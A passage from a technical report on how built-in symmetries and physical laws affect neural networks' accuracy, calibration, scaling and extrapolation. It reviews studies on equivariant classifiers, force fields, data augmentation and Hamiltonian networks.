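where $Gx$ is the orbit of $x$ and $p$ the density of the data. Adding up the dissent of all the orbits gives a lower bound on the classifier's error:

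$$\text{err}(h) \ge \int_F k(Gx)\,dx,$$

where $F$ contains one representative of each orbit. Suppose that two inputs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 share an orbit but have different labels. The classifier should give both the label of the likelier one, and its error is then 0.3. More data or a larger network cannot reduce this, though a flexible enough network can reach it.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 20 points on a circle, each blue or orange. The classifier is invariant to reflection across the horizontal axis, so it must give each point in the upper half the same label as its mirror image below. The points form ten mirror pairs, five on the left and five on the right. On the left, the two points in every pair have different colours, so the classifier gets one point in each pair wrong, and its error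 there is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. On the right, only one pair is mismatched, so the error is 1 out of 10, or 0.1. Overall, the classifier is wrong on at least 6 of the 20 points, an error of 0.3.

A classifier that is invariant to every rotation has to give all 20 points the same colour. Its lowest possible error is again 0.3, which it reaches by choosing blue, the colour of 14 of the points. The much stronger assumption does not reduce accuracy any further here, but it leaves the classifier unable to tell the points apart.

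Wang and colleagues tested the bound on digits with a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. Since an upside-down 6 is a 9, they expected the network to get half the sixes and nines wrong, which would limit its accuracy on printed digits to 90%. These are the percentages it got right, next to those of an ordinary convolutional network:

| Test digits | Ordinary network | Symmetric network |
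|---|---|---|
| Printed, all | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| Printed sixes | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Printed nines | 96.1 | 76.2 |
| Handwritten, all | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| Handwritten twos | 98.6 | 91.8 |

The symmetric network scored slightly above its supposed limit, probably because a rotated 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. The handwritten twos are a more useful warning, because a designer who thought about sixes and nines might still forget that a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5.

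Extrinsic symmetry forces no errors on familiar data, because the inputs that must share a label never both appear in that data. It can still make a task harder to learn. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot arm had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different sets of grey shades, so a mirror-symmetric controller could in principle tell them apart. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, while an ordinary network, which could distinguish left from right directly, succeeded 99.5% of the time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* had suggested that extrinsic symmetry may help learning. The effect evidently depends on whether the symmetry hides information the task needs.

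### Symmetry and calibration

A classifier with the wrong symmetry built in must make errors, but its confidence can still match its accuracy. On the circle of 20 points, the reflection-invariant classifier could report a confidence of 0.9 for every point on the right and 0.5 for every point on the left. It would be wrong 30% of the time, but its ECE would be zero.

Berman and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the ECE of invariant classifiers and conclude that calibration is "provably worse" when the symmetry is wrong, but the bounds do not establish that much. For the circle, the upper bound is 0.9 if the classifier uses different confidence levels on the two sides and 0.7 if it uses one level for all the points, so it rules out very little. The lower bound applies only to classifiers that sometimes report less confidence than the lowest accuracy the symmetry allows, and it is about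 0.001 in the paper's worked example. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a wrong symmetry harms calibration in practice.

For classification, the clearest experiment uses "Swiss rolls", two spirals of points, one above the other. In the original task, a point's height is enough to determine its class, but the symmetric network ignores height. Berman and colleagues varied how often the points in the two layers had matching labels. When most of the labels conflicted, the symmetric network's accuracy was below about 70% and its ECE rose to as much as 25%. An unconstrained network's accuracy and ECE stayed roughly level throughout. The symmetric network could have reported 50% confidence wherever the layers conflicted, but it did not learn to do so. Berman and colleagues designed this dataset to show that such harm is possible, and they don't claim that it is typical.

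They also tested a correct symmetry, on photographs of galaxies from two sky surveys. Galaxies have no natural "up", so their shape class doesn't depend on orientation. The researchers compared an ordinary convolutional network with networks that shared weights over increasing numbers of rotations, up to twelve, and in another series over reflections as well. In the rotation series, the parameter count rose only from 1.19 million to 1.23 million, so size is unlikely to explain the differences. Accuracy generally rose with the number of rotations, especially on sharper images. ECE fluctuated without steadily improving, in both surveys and at several levels of blur.

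This result makes sense because the symmetry makes the network give rotated copies of a galaxy the same confidence, but doesn't specify what that confidence should be. A network can become both more accurate and more confident, so the gap between accuracy and confidence may grow or shrink. The experiment shows that a correct symmetry does not reliably improve calibration on familiar data. Because the test galaxies came from the same distribution as the training galaxies, the experiment does not test the guarantee that calibration carries over to new orientations.

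### When a wrong assumption looks like noise

For regression, where the output is a number or a vector, a wrong symmetry forces errors in a similar way. Suppose $x$ and $gx$ are equally common and their true values are 2 and 6. An invariant network must predict the same value for both. The mean, 4, minimizes the average squared error, which is then also 4. In general, the minimum mean squared error on an orbit is the variance of the true values within it.

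If the network also estimates the noise in the data, it can wrongly attribute this error to noise. The true values scatter around its prediction with a variance of 4, so it can report a noise variance of 4 even though the data contain no noise. In this report's terms, it presents epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. Someone who trusts the network's estimate will conclude that the data are too noisy for a better prediction, when the error comes from the model.

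Berman and colleagues call this aleatoric bleed. They measure it as the average squared difference between the aleatoric uncertainty a network reports and the true noise level. In tasks without noise, any reported aleatoric uncertainty counts as bleed.

In their first test, networks predicted an arrow for each point in a plane. In one version, the correct arrow is the point's position vector turned by 90 degrees, so the arrows swirl around the centre. The equivariant network has built-in rotation and reflection symmetry in three dimensions, so it cannot produce these arrows. Rotating space around the line through the centre and a point $x$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so it must also leave the predicted arrow unchanged, and this is only possible if the arrow lies along that line. The true arrow is at right angles to the line, so the best prediction under squared error is an arrow of length zero.

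The trained network did almost exactly this. Its arrows were so short that they had to be magnified a hundredfold to be visible, and it reported a very high variance. Its loss, which scores the prediction and the variance together, was still fairly close to that of an unconstrained network, so the loss did little to reveal the failure. In the other version, the true arrows point along the line to the centre, so the symmetry is correct, and the equivariant network predicted better than the unconstrained one and had less bleed.

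The researchers then turned to small molecules, where rotation symmetry is correct and the properties have no random noise. They used evidential regression, in which a network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the uncertainties are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The data alone cannot determine how the uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 4$ and $\nu = 2$, the aleatoric part is 2 and the epistemic part is 1. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, both are 1.5. The two settings give the same probability to every possible answer, so they fit any dataset equally well.

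On ten properties where an equivariant network and a baseline had similar prediction errors, the equivariant network had less bleed on four and more on six. The paper concludes that correct symmetry has little effect on bleed. This fits most of the results, but on two of the energy measures, the equivariant network's bleed was about 3.03, while the baseline's was below 0.01. The paper reports that training with this loss was unstable, which may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, correct symmetry did not reliably help the networks separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to noise.

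### Exact along the circle, ordinary along the radius

The galaxy and molecule experiments tested networks on familiar data. Rocha and colleagues tested accuracy and uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, using the two-input function $1/r^2$, where $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ is the distance from the origin. They compared an ordinary ReLU ensemble, which does badly on this function outside the training range, with an ensemble invariant to O(2), the group of all rotations and reflections of the plane. Each member of the invariant ensemble computes $r$ exactly, discards the angle, and passes only $r$ to a network that has to learn $1/r^2$ from examples.

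The O(2) ensemble's built-in symmetry preserved its accuracy and uncertainty estimates at angles missing from the training data, but not at unseen radii. At the new angles, its error was 0.046, about the same as its 0.049 on familiar inputs. The disagreement among its members was 1.85 times the error, compared with 1.78 on familiar inputs, so its uncertainty estimates were a little too high in both cases. At unseen radii, its error rose to 4.88, twice the ordinary ensemble's 2.42, and the disagreement among its members was not a reliable warning of that error.

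This was a small artificial test in a preprint, and the target was chosen to have exactly the same symmetry as the network. The unchanged error at new angles follows from the mathematics and would recur in any correct implementation. The twofold disadvantage at new radii is an empirical result from a single function, with no reported spread over repeated runs, and might be different for another target or range of radii.

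Rocha and colleagues explain the result with the rule that an output is subject to the limits of every fitted part used to compute it, and of no other part. In the O(2) network, changing the angle has no effect on $r$, so no fitted part receives an unfamiliar value. A change of radius, however, goes directly into the fitted network. An engineer can therefore predict where such a model will fail by tracing how it computes an answer, before running any experiment.

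The rule also explains why small errors can matter in long calculations. Let stage $k$ of a calculation add an error of at most $\varepsilon_k$, and let stage $j$ multiply any error it receives by at most $L_j$. After $n$ stages, the total error is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} L_j.$$

If each stage has an error of 0.0001 and the factor is 2, this limit is 0.0001 after one stage and about 105 after twenty. If every stage is exact, the limit stays at zero.

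### The claim that only exact structure extrapolates

Rocha and colleagues make the much broader claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. They mean that the computation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree by construction on every possible input. They call this criterion exactness at inference. A formula for $x^2$ meets it, unlike a network that has fitted $x^2$ closely between −3 and 3. The criterion allows approximate methods during training, so a network may help find the formula as long as the formula makes the predictions.

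The strength of the claim depends partly on what "generalises" means. Only an exact model can generalise, almost by definition, if the word means agreeing with the true process everywhere, but there are plenty of counterexamples if it means being useful on unfamiliar inputs. Rocha and colleagues discuss one, a system called GraIL that predicts missing links in networks of facts. It works on entities it has never encountered, although it scores possible links with a fitted approximation. They answer that its success is a matter of degree, which is fair, but most users want that kind of success.

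Many tasks don't need an exact answer. A ReLU network that continues $x^2$ as a straight line gives a value that is far too low at $x = 12$, but it is still right if the question is only whether the value exceeds 50. Among the language models with different attention functions, the sigmoid models predicted scientific papers clearly better than the softmax models, although neither kind of attention reproduces the process by which people write such papers. The criterion puts both kinds of model in the same class, so it cannot predict that difference.

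It is also hard to apply where nobody can write down the process that generated the data. One can check whether a model matches the function $1/r^2$, but no comparable formula determines whether a photograph shows a spiral galaxy. A network that shares weights over twelve rotations only approximates full rotation symmetry, but it was still more accurate than networks with fewer rotations, at least on familiar galaxies.

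The authors say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a fitted model that agrees exactly with a curved law under shifts chosen to make it fail, which is almost impossible by the definition of "fitted". Another, much easier to look for, is error on unfamiliar inputs that keeps falling as data or parameters grow, even though the network cannot represent the underlying process exactly. Separately, Berman and colleagues cite several studies in which the advantage of equivariant networks shrinks on very large datasets.

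## Whether data and scale can replace built-in structure

If the advantage of symmetric networks shrinks as datasets grow, a designer with enough data and computing power could leave the symmetry out. The best-known argument for doing so is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*.

### The bitter lesson as a prediction

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen roughly exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But Sutton writes that far more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". In his notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen names search and learning as the main methods that can use the additional computation.

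Scaling laws turn this into something measurable. In many tasks, a network's error $L$ falls as a power of the compute $C$ spent on training:

$$L(C) = F\,C^{-\gamma}.$$

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The scaling exponent $\gamma$ determines how fast the error falls, and $F$ sets the level from which it falls.

If built-in structure lowers $F$ without changing $\gamma$, the structured network stays ahead by a constant factor, and a plain network can match it with a fixed multiple of the compute, which falling prices will eventually make affordable. If structure raises $\gamma$, that multiple grows with scale, and cheaper computers won't close the gap. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge later holds back progress suggests that structure lowers $\gamma$, in which case the plain network would overtake the structured one at some budget and stay ahead.

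### Colliding objects

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) measured $F$ and $\gamma$ on a simulated physics task in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' positions at two moments and must predict them at a third. The correct answer is equivariant, so rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, transforms the answer in the same way.

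The researchers compared a standard Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a Transformer equivariant to all these transformations. They used budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and practically unlimited data. The best error at each budget followed

$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The equivariant network had roughly half the error of the plain one throughout this range. To match it on this task, the plain network needs $2^{1/0.268} \approx 13$ times as much compute. If the price of computation halved every two years, that much compute would cost as much as the original amount does now after seven or eight years.

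The plain network's exponent is slightly larger, so the two formulas cross at about 10²⁷ FLOPs. Sutton would expect such a crossing, but this one is at a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents also overlap almost completely, so the measurements are just as consistent with curves that never meet.

Counting operations also makes the equivariant network look more efficient than it is in practice. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in actual training time, and that the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently because it performs many small operations. With existing code, much of the thirteenfold advantage could disappear if training were measured in hours.

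In a second experiment, they fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples over five orders of magnitude. The equivariant network's lead grew as the number of examples fell. They then tried data augmentation, or training on randomly transformed copies of the examples. This made the plain Transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one when it was trained for thousands of passes over the data, but made no difference with a single pass.

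The "plain" Transformer had some built-in structure too. Both networks ignored the order in which the objects' surfaces were listed, and both moved each object as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity had substantially improved performance in preliminary tests. The experiment therefore shows how well scale can replace one assumption when several others are kept.

The two networks also need to be scaled differently, and using the same rule for both would handicap one of them. To make the best use of 100 times more compute, the plain Transformer should be about 4 times larger and train on about 26 times as much data, while the equivariant one should be about 23 times larger and train on about 4 times as much data.

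### Force fields

Results on molecules fit Sutton's argument less well. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, in place of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The energy is invariant to rotation, and the forces are equivariant.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules and measured their error on 27,000 others. All four use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly updates its state from the states of nearby atoms. The last two columns follow from the exponents:

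| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent $\gamma$ | Loss after 100 times more compute | Extra compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None built in | 0.142 | 0.52 of the original | 132-fold |
| EGNN | Equivariant, with simple arrows as features | 0.173 | 0.45 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 0.31 | 15-fold |
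| eSEN | Equivariant, with finer directional features | 0.403 | 0.16 | 6-fold |

On these figures, the advantage of structure grows with scale. It also grew when the researchers measured compute in hours on identical hardware, so inefficient code does not explain it.

Symmetry alone does not seem to be enough to produce the higher exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report, although they conclude that designers should not leave the model to discover symmetry. EGNN respects rotation exactly, yet its exponent is only 0.03 above the plain network's. Most of the improvement, from 0.173 to 0.403, occurs among networks that all have the symmetry. These networks differ in how much geometric detail they can represent, and GemNet-OC also combines information from four atoms at a time. Allowing finer directional features in eSEN also raised the exponent, although eSEN already had the symmetry. Symmetry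 may still make such features practical.

The paper notes that a molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotation symmetry removes only three degrees of freedom. It is hard to see how that alone could nearly triple an exponent, and the paper leaves the explanation to future theory.

Augmentation helped less here than with the colliding objects. In one experiment, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the molecules, going over them 100 times. Without augmentation, the plain network eventually overfitted and stopped following its power law. Training it on randomly rotated copies restored an exponent of about 0.14, the same as with fresh data, but eSEN's lead kept growing. The Transformer that caught up on colliding objects had gone over its data thousands of times, so the two findings can both be right.

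### A Transformer without a map of neighbours

The plain network in that comparison used message passing because ordinary Transformers had trained unstably. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got one to work. Their model receives the raw coordinates and types of the atoms, with no list of which atoms are neighbours. They scaled it to a billion parameters and compared it with a small eSEN at about the same training compute, roughly 10²⁰ FLOPs, and on the same 4 million training molecules:

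| | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Energy error (meV) | 129.77 | 117.99 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.01 | 18.35 |
| Time per prediction for 100 atoms (ms) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The Transformer's energy error is 9% lower, but its force error is 41% higher. It is faster despite having over 160 times as many parameters, because its large, regular multiplications suit current hardware.

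The researchers then examined how the Transformer's attention between two atoms depends on the distance $r$ between them. In the early layers, the attention falls roughly as $1/r^2$, like electrostatic force, and in later layers roughly as $1/r$, like electrostatic energy. The attention drops off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of message-passing networks usually stop counting atoms as neighbours. In a separate test with artificial energies that followed a known power of the distance, the attention's exponent came closer to the true exponent as the model and the dataset grew.

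Attention is only one intermediate quantity, so its striking resemblance to physics doesn't prove that the network calculates energies the way a physicist would. Attention also stops falling beyond about 20 ångströms, which Kreiman and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of such distant pairs in the training data. A law written into the architecture would have continued to hold past that point.

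They also report that the Transformer learned rotation symmetry from data. When they rotated molecules, the model's predicted forces had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original predictions rotated the same way. (A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, while an equivariant network gives exactly 1.) However, they had randomly rotated the molecules in both stages of training. "Without physical priors" therefore fairly describes the architecture but not the whole procedure, because the researchers knew about the symmetry and supplied it through the data.

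### How both force-field results can be true

These two papers appear to reach opposite conclusions. Extending Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fitted curves to 10²⁰ FLOPs would put the plain network's loss at more than 25 times eSEN's, but the Transformer was not nearly that far behind. The calculation is rough because it relies on extrapolation and the two papers define their losses differently, yet the discrepancy is large enough to need an explanation.

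Differences between the plain networks are part of the explanation. The exponent of 0.142 describes one message-passing network that got worse when its designers added layers. It does not apply to all networks without built-in symmetry, and a Transformer may well have a better exponent.

The studies also chose eSEN's size differently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used the best model size for each compute budget, while Kreiman and colleagues compared their Transformer with a single small eSEN, which was probably too small to make good use of that much compute. A comparison at one budget also can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as compute increases. To settle the question, someone would have to train a good Transformer and eSEN at many budgets, using the best size of each model for each budget.

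According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of the system for predicting protein structures, found no benefit in equivariance and chose a non-equivariant network with data augmentation. Its success shows that a plain architecture can do excellent work on a problem with an exact symmetry. But this evidence has the same limitation, because a decision about one system at one scale doesn't show how much extra compute the network needed without built-in symmetry, or whether that amount would rise or fall in a larger system.

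### Molecules unlike the training set

Scaling laws usually describe error on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents, like those for the colliding objects, measure how fast a network improves on these familiar inputs. Faster improvement on them does not necessarily carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

Kreiman and colleagues' comparison goes further, because its test molecules have chemical compositions that the dataset's designers kept out of training. This is covariate shift, since the same quantum mechanics determines the energy of every molecule. The shift is probably mild, consisting largely of new combinations of familiar elements. On this test, at least, a network with no built-in symmetry performed similarly to one that had it.

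Other built-in assumptions can make a network worse on unfamiliar inputs. A message-passing network needs a rule for deciding which atoms are neighbours, usually a fixed cutoff distance. Kreiman and colleagues cite earlier work by two of their team, which found that such networks overfit to the neighbour patterns in their training data and struggle with new molecular geometries. Their Transformer has no such rule, and its later layers attend over longer distances when an atom is isolated. This is a reasonable argument for leaving out the neighbour rule, but not for leaving out rotation symmetry, which is exact.

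They also ran a small test of uncertainty. In its first stage of training, the Transformer learns a probability distribution over whole molecules with their forces and energies, so it can calculate how probable a new one is. On a collection of drug-like molecules and protein fragments, three other force fields tended to make larger force errors on molecules that the Transformer rated less probable. The correlation was stronger for a Transformer with a billion parameters than for one with 163 million. So scale made the probability a better indicator of likely errors, without any built-in notion of distance from the data. The probability ranks molecules by how likely a model is to fail on them, but it doesn't estimate how large the error will be, so the test doesn't measure calibration.

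### Photographs

In vision, augmentation competes with built-in structure on less favourable ground, since few transformations of a photograph are exact symmetries. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured its value in units of real data. Let $f_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the accuracy of a network trained on $x$ real images, and $f_{\text{aug}}(x)$ its accuracy when the same images are augmented. The augmentation is then worth

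$$f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\bigr) - x$$

extra images. If 20,000 augmented images give the same accuracy as 60,000 plain ones, the augmentation is worth 40,000 images.

They trained networks on up to about 200,000 small colour photographs. With a training set of 50,000 images, TrivialAug, a mixture of 14 kinds of distortion combined with flips and crops, helped as much as adding about 100,000 images. Its benefit fell quickly as the training set grew, because distorted pictures do not look quite like real ones, and with enough real pictures the difference starts to hurt. Mirror flips helped less at first but remained useful for longer, and according to the fitted curves they would still help with 350,000 images.

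The researchers also compared augmenting the training data with flipped images to three ways of making a network exactly invariant to flips, one of which averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image. All three did better than a network with neither augmentation nor built-in invariance. But augmentation beat all three on small and medium datasets, and the invariant networks caught up only on large ones.

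This is the opposite of what happened with the colliding objects, and of the usual expectation that built-in structure helps most when data are scarce. Geiping and colleagues attribute it to a side effect of augmentation. Random changes to the images keep training noisy, which steers it towards solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, and such solutions tend to generalise better. An invariant architecture provides the symmetry but does not add this noise. The size of the symmetry may matter too. A flip relates each image to only one other, while rotation in space relates each molecule to infinitely many, so building in an exact flip symmetry is less useful.

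The most relevant result for unfamiliar inputs comes from CIFAR-10-C, a set of test photographs with added blur, noise, fog and similar damage. The stronger augmentations, which build in the assumption that such distortions don't change what a picture shows, raised accuracy on these photographs more than any number of additional ordinary training photographs did. Adding ordinary photographs helped only up to a point, after which accuracy on the damaged ones levelled off.

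These gains are in accuracy, and augmentation may also lead models to misrepresent their uncertainty, as Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues argue in work cited by Geiping and colleagues. For example, a Bayesian model might treat ten distorted copies of a photograph as ten independent observations, and so count the evidence from that photograph ten times.

Results from web-scale training sets also suggest that variety matters. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions, lost much less accuracy on several unfamiliar kinds of photograph than earlier classifiers did. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons and found that the main one was the more diverse training distribution. The size of the training set, the use of language and the form of the loss contributed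 little or nothing. "Scale" is therefore a misleading name for what helped, since collecting ten times as many pictures from the earlier classifiers' source would not have had the same effect.

Other researchers have looked for a learned preference that makes networks robust. One popular candidate is shape bias, the tendency to recognise objects by outline rather than surface texture. People usually see a cat when shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, but many image classifiers choose the elephant. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. None of the preferences they measured, including shape bias, could predict how well a network generalised overall. A preference that seems sensible to people is apparently not a reliable guide to generalisation, at least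 when the network learns it in training rather than having it built in as an exact constraint.

### Soft biases as a middle course

A designer who suspects a symmetry but isn't sure of it can build it in as a soft bias, the kind that Wilson favours. Finzi, Benton and Wilson proposed one way to do this in 2021, under the name residual pathway priors. Each layer is the sum of two parts,

$$y = (A + B)\,x,$$

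where the matrix $A$ must respect the symmetry and $B$ is unrestricted. The loss includes a small penalty $\lambda_A$ on the squared weights of $A$ and a larger penalty $\lambda_B$ on those of $B$.

Suppose the data are best fit by a symmetric pattern of strength 1. Either part could supply it, since an unrestricted matrix can also be symmetric. If $A$ contributes $a$ and $B$ contributes $b = 1 - a$, the total penalty $\lambda_A a^2 + \lambda_B b^2$ is lowest at $b = \lambda_A/(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$. If $\lambda_B$ is 99 times as large as $\lambda_A$, the unrestricted part contributes only 0.01, and the layer relies almost entirely on its symmetric part. If the data contradict the symmetry, as with sixes and nines, only $B$ can fit them. The misfit adds up over all the examples while the penalty for using $B$ stays the same size, so enough data will outweigh a wrong assumption.

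Like other soft biases, this one loses the guarantee far from the data. Unless $B$ is exactly zero, nothing limits how differently the network treats a molecule in orientations absent from training.

Another option is to keep the architecture plain and add a penalty for breaking the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried this with their plain force field. For every molecule, they generated five randomly rotated copies and added the network's errors on them to the loss. The network made slightly better use of additional data, but its compute exponent did not change. Since each step processed six molecules instead of one, the loss at a given budget was almost 30% higher ($6^{0.14} \approx 1.29$). They tested only this penalty and acknowledge that another might scale differently.

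Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, apply the penalty inside the network instead. Their method, TransIP, trains a Transformer $f$ that turns a molecule $m$ into a list of numbers, along with a small helper network $T$ that has to predict how a rotation $g$ changes this list. The penalty is

$$\lVert f(gm) - T(g, f(m)) \rVert^2,$$

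so the Transformer learns to represent rotations in a regular way without any constraint on its layers. After five passes over 1 million molecules, the force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same Transformer with ordinary augmentation.

With 4 million molecules, TransIP's error was 147 and the baseline's was 180, so the reduction fell from 57% to 19%. The baseline was also weak. Its larger versions did worse than its smallest one, with force errors of up to 485, which suggests that they had not trained for long enough. Kreiman and colleagues' Transformer, which also relied on augmentation, reached 18.35 on the same test molecules after much longer training. TransIP seems to speed up the learning of symmetry, but the experiment doesn't show that it produces a better final model.

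Elhag and colleagues also trained TransIP for 80 passes and compared it with published equivariant networks on molecules with unfamiliar compositions. These are the force errors in meV/Å, for the largest TransIP and two sizes of eSEN:

| Type of molecule | eSEN, small | eSEN, medium | TransIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomolecules | 8.12 | 3.38 | 11.00 |
| Electrolytes | 12.64 | 6.51 | 14.20 |
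| Neutral organics | 20.17 | 9.26 | 23.80 |
| Metal complexes | 40.44 | 27.31 | 38.50 |
| All | 13.01 | 6.78 | 14.70 |

TransIP is nearly as accurate as the small eSEN overall and slightly more accurate on metal complexes, where every model has its largest errors. The medium eSEN is much more accurate on every type of molecule, so the paper's claim that learned symmetry is "comparable" to built-in symmetry depends on which eSEN is used for the comparison. The large TransIP is faster than the small eSEN, processing about 25,000 atoms per second compared with 15,000.

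For these longer runs, the researchers also gave TransIP the distances between atoms and used them to adjust its attention. These distances do not change when a molecule rotates, so the strongest version of TransIP has some built-in symmetry, even though the method was meant to work without it.

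## Physical laws built into the model

A rotationally symmetric force field gives a molecule the same energy in every orientation, but the symmetry doesn't determine what that energy is. Physical laws are often more specific. The equation for a mass on a spring determines the mass's future motion from its present position and velocity, even at spring lengths and times outside the training data. If the equation is right, building it into a network should help it extrapolate.

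Designers build physical laws into neural networks in three main ways. They can choose an architecture that satisfies a law whatever its weights are, such as a Hamiltonian neural network. They can add a penalty to the loss for violating an equation, as in a physics-informed neural network (PINN). Or they can build a hybrid model, which keeps a conventional simulator and uses neural networks only for the processes it represents poorly.

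### Learning the energy instead of the motion

Hamilton's equations describe a mechanical system by its position $q$, its momentum $p$ (mass times velocity) and a function $H(q,p)$, the Hamiltonian, which in simple systems is the total energy:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the energy is $H = p^2/2m + kq^2/2$. Its derivatives give $dq/dt = p/m$, which is the velocity, and $dp/dt = -kq$, which is the spring's force. If $m = k = 1$ and the mass starts at rest at $q = 1$, its position is $\cos t$ and its energy stays at 0.5.

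A Hamiltonian network, a design that Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes $q$ and $p$ and outputs a single number, the learned energy $\hat H$. The computer differentiates $\hat H$, inserts the derivatives into Hamilton's equations and moves the system forward in small time steps. Training adjusts the weights until the resulting motion matches recorded trajectories. Along the predicted motion, the learned energy cannot change:

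$$\frac{d\hat H}{dt} = \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

Apart from small numerical errors, this is true for any weights, even random ones.

### Why conserved energy does not guarantee the right trajectory

Suppose the network learns $\hat H = 1.1H$. The equations become $dq/dt = 1.1p$ and $dp/dt = -1.1q$, so the predicted mass swings 10% too fast. The learned energy and the true energy both stay constant, but after five real swings the predicted mass has completed five and a half, so the network predicts $q = -1$ when the true position is $q = 1$.

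With less tidy errors, the true energy drifts too. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, point out that the motion depends only on the slopes of $\hat H$, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in its value. They prove that if the predicted rates of change are off by at most $\delta$, and the motion stays in a bounded region, the error in the true energy after time $T$ is at most

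$$T\,\delta\,\max\lVert\nabla H\rVert.$$

This limit grows linearly with time, while errors in position and momentum can grow exponentially in a chaotic system. The limit also applies to networks without Hamiltonian structure. In the paper's experiments, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than unconstrained networks with the same trajectory error.

Rocha and colleagues say this gap between energy conservation and trajectory accuracy follows from their rule that an output has the limits of every fitted part used to compute it. Hamilton's equations are exact, but the network has to fit $\hat H$. If the training data cover stretches of up to 3 and the learned energy continues in a straight line from there, the predicted force would stay at about 3. At a stretch of 6 it should be 6, yet the network would still conserve its learned energy perfectly.

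### Which assumption helps

Gruver and colleagues separately examined the assumptions that a Hamiltonian network combines. The network conserves its learned energy. It is also symplectic, which for a single mass means that a patch of starting states in the plane of $q$ and $p$ may change shape over time but keeps its area. Most versions also have second-order structure, meaning that position changes only through velocity, and forces change only the velocity. The researchers used a neural ODE as the baseline, a network that outputs the rates of change directly and has none of these three properties. They tested the networks on simulated pendulums, over trajectories 20 times as long as those in training.

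Adding a penalty that pushed the neural ODE towards symplectic motion brought no real benefit. Building in second-order structure closed most of the gap to the Hamiltonian networks. With this structure, the network predicts only the acceleration, because the rate of change of position is the velocity by definition. A gap remained on pendulums described by joint angles, for which the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the acceleration. There was no gap on pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates.

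The difference matters more when energy is not conserved. On simulated robots, which have motors and touch the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system because they had trouble fitting even the training data. The neural ODE with second-order structure did best. It assumes that velocity is the rate of change of position, which remains true when energy is not conserved. On a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, however, the plain neural ODE did best, which the paper tentatively attributes to the more structured networks being harder to train.

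Follow-up work also supports building in a simple constraint. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) uses one network for kinetic energy and another for potential energy, and finds that encouraging this split through training is redundant once it is built into the architecture. According to Gruver and colleagues, the split gives Hamiltonian networks their second-order structure.

### Whether a network finds the law by itself

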